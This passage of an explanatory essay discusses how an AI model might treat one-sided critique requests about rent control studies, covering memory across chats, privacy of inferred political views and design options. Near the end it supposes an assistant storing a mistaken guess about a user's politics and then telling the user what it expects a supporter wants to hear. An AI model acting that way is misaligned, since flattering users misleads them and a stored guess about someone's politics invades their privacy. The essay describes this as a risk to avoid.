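The supporter may reply that they only need the case against these five. The assistant should then drop the subject for the rest of the conversation, because the supporter has explained what the lists are for. But if they later ask, "So is the evidence against rent control weak?", the fact that only one side was examined becomes relevant again, because the question is about the research as a whole and the assistant can't answer it from five lists of faults.

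### Memory across conversations

The supporter might make those five requests in five separate chats over several months. An assistant with no memory would treat each request as the first. Claude has features for searching past chats and building a memory from them. According to Anthropic's prompt, users can turn both on or off.

With memory, the assistant could notice when a user asks it to attack only one side across several chats. It could also skip the flag today, or compare the two lists, if the supporter asked last week for everything wrong with the California study. Without memory, a user who carefully examines each side in a separate chat looks one-sided every time.

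The published prompt doesn't show whether Claude has any instructions about mentioning one-sided requests from earlier chats. Willison quotes Claude's own explanation that its instructions about memory and past chats come in separate blocks, which Anthropic leaves out of the published version.

A record of whose studies someone attacks is a privacy problem because it can reveal their politics. The supporter may never have told the assistant what they think of rent control, but five requests would make it easy to guess. European Union law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions. A flag that begins "Over the past three months, you've asked me to criticise..." would probably feel like surveillance, even to someone who had left the memory feature on. On a shared computer, it could also expose the user's views to a relative or colleague.

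The assistant's guess about the user's views might also be wrong. A lawyer makes requests that serve a client's interests, and a debater may have been assigned a side by coin toss. If the assistant stored "supports rent control" in its memory, it could carry that mistake into unrelated conversations and start telling the user what it expects a supporter to want to hear.

An assistant could avoid much of this by remembering only which documents it has examined and what it looked for in them. Even that record could reveal a person's politics, so the user should be able to see and delete it. The assistant could also wait for the user to raise the subject. If the supporter asks, "Which of these studies have we checked?", it can give them the list, and they can see which studies are missing.
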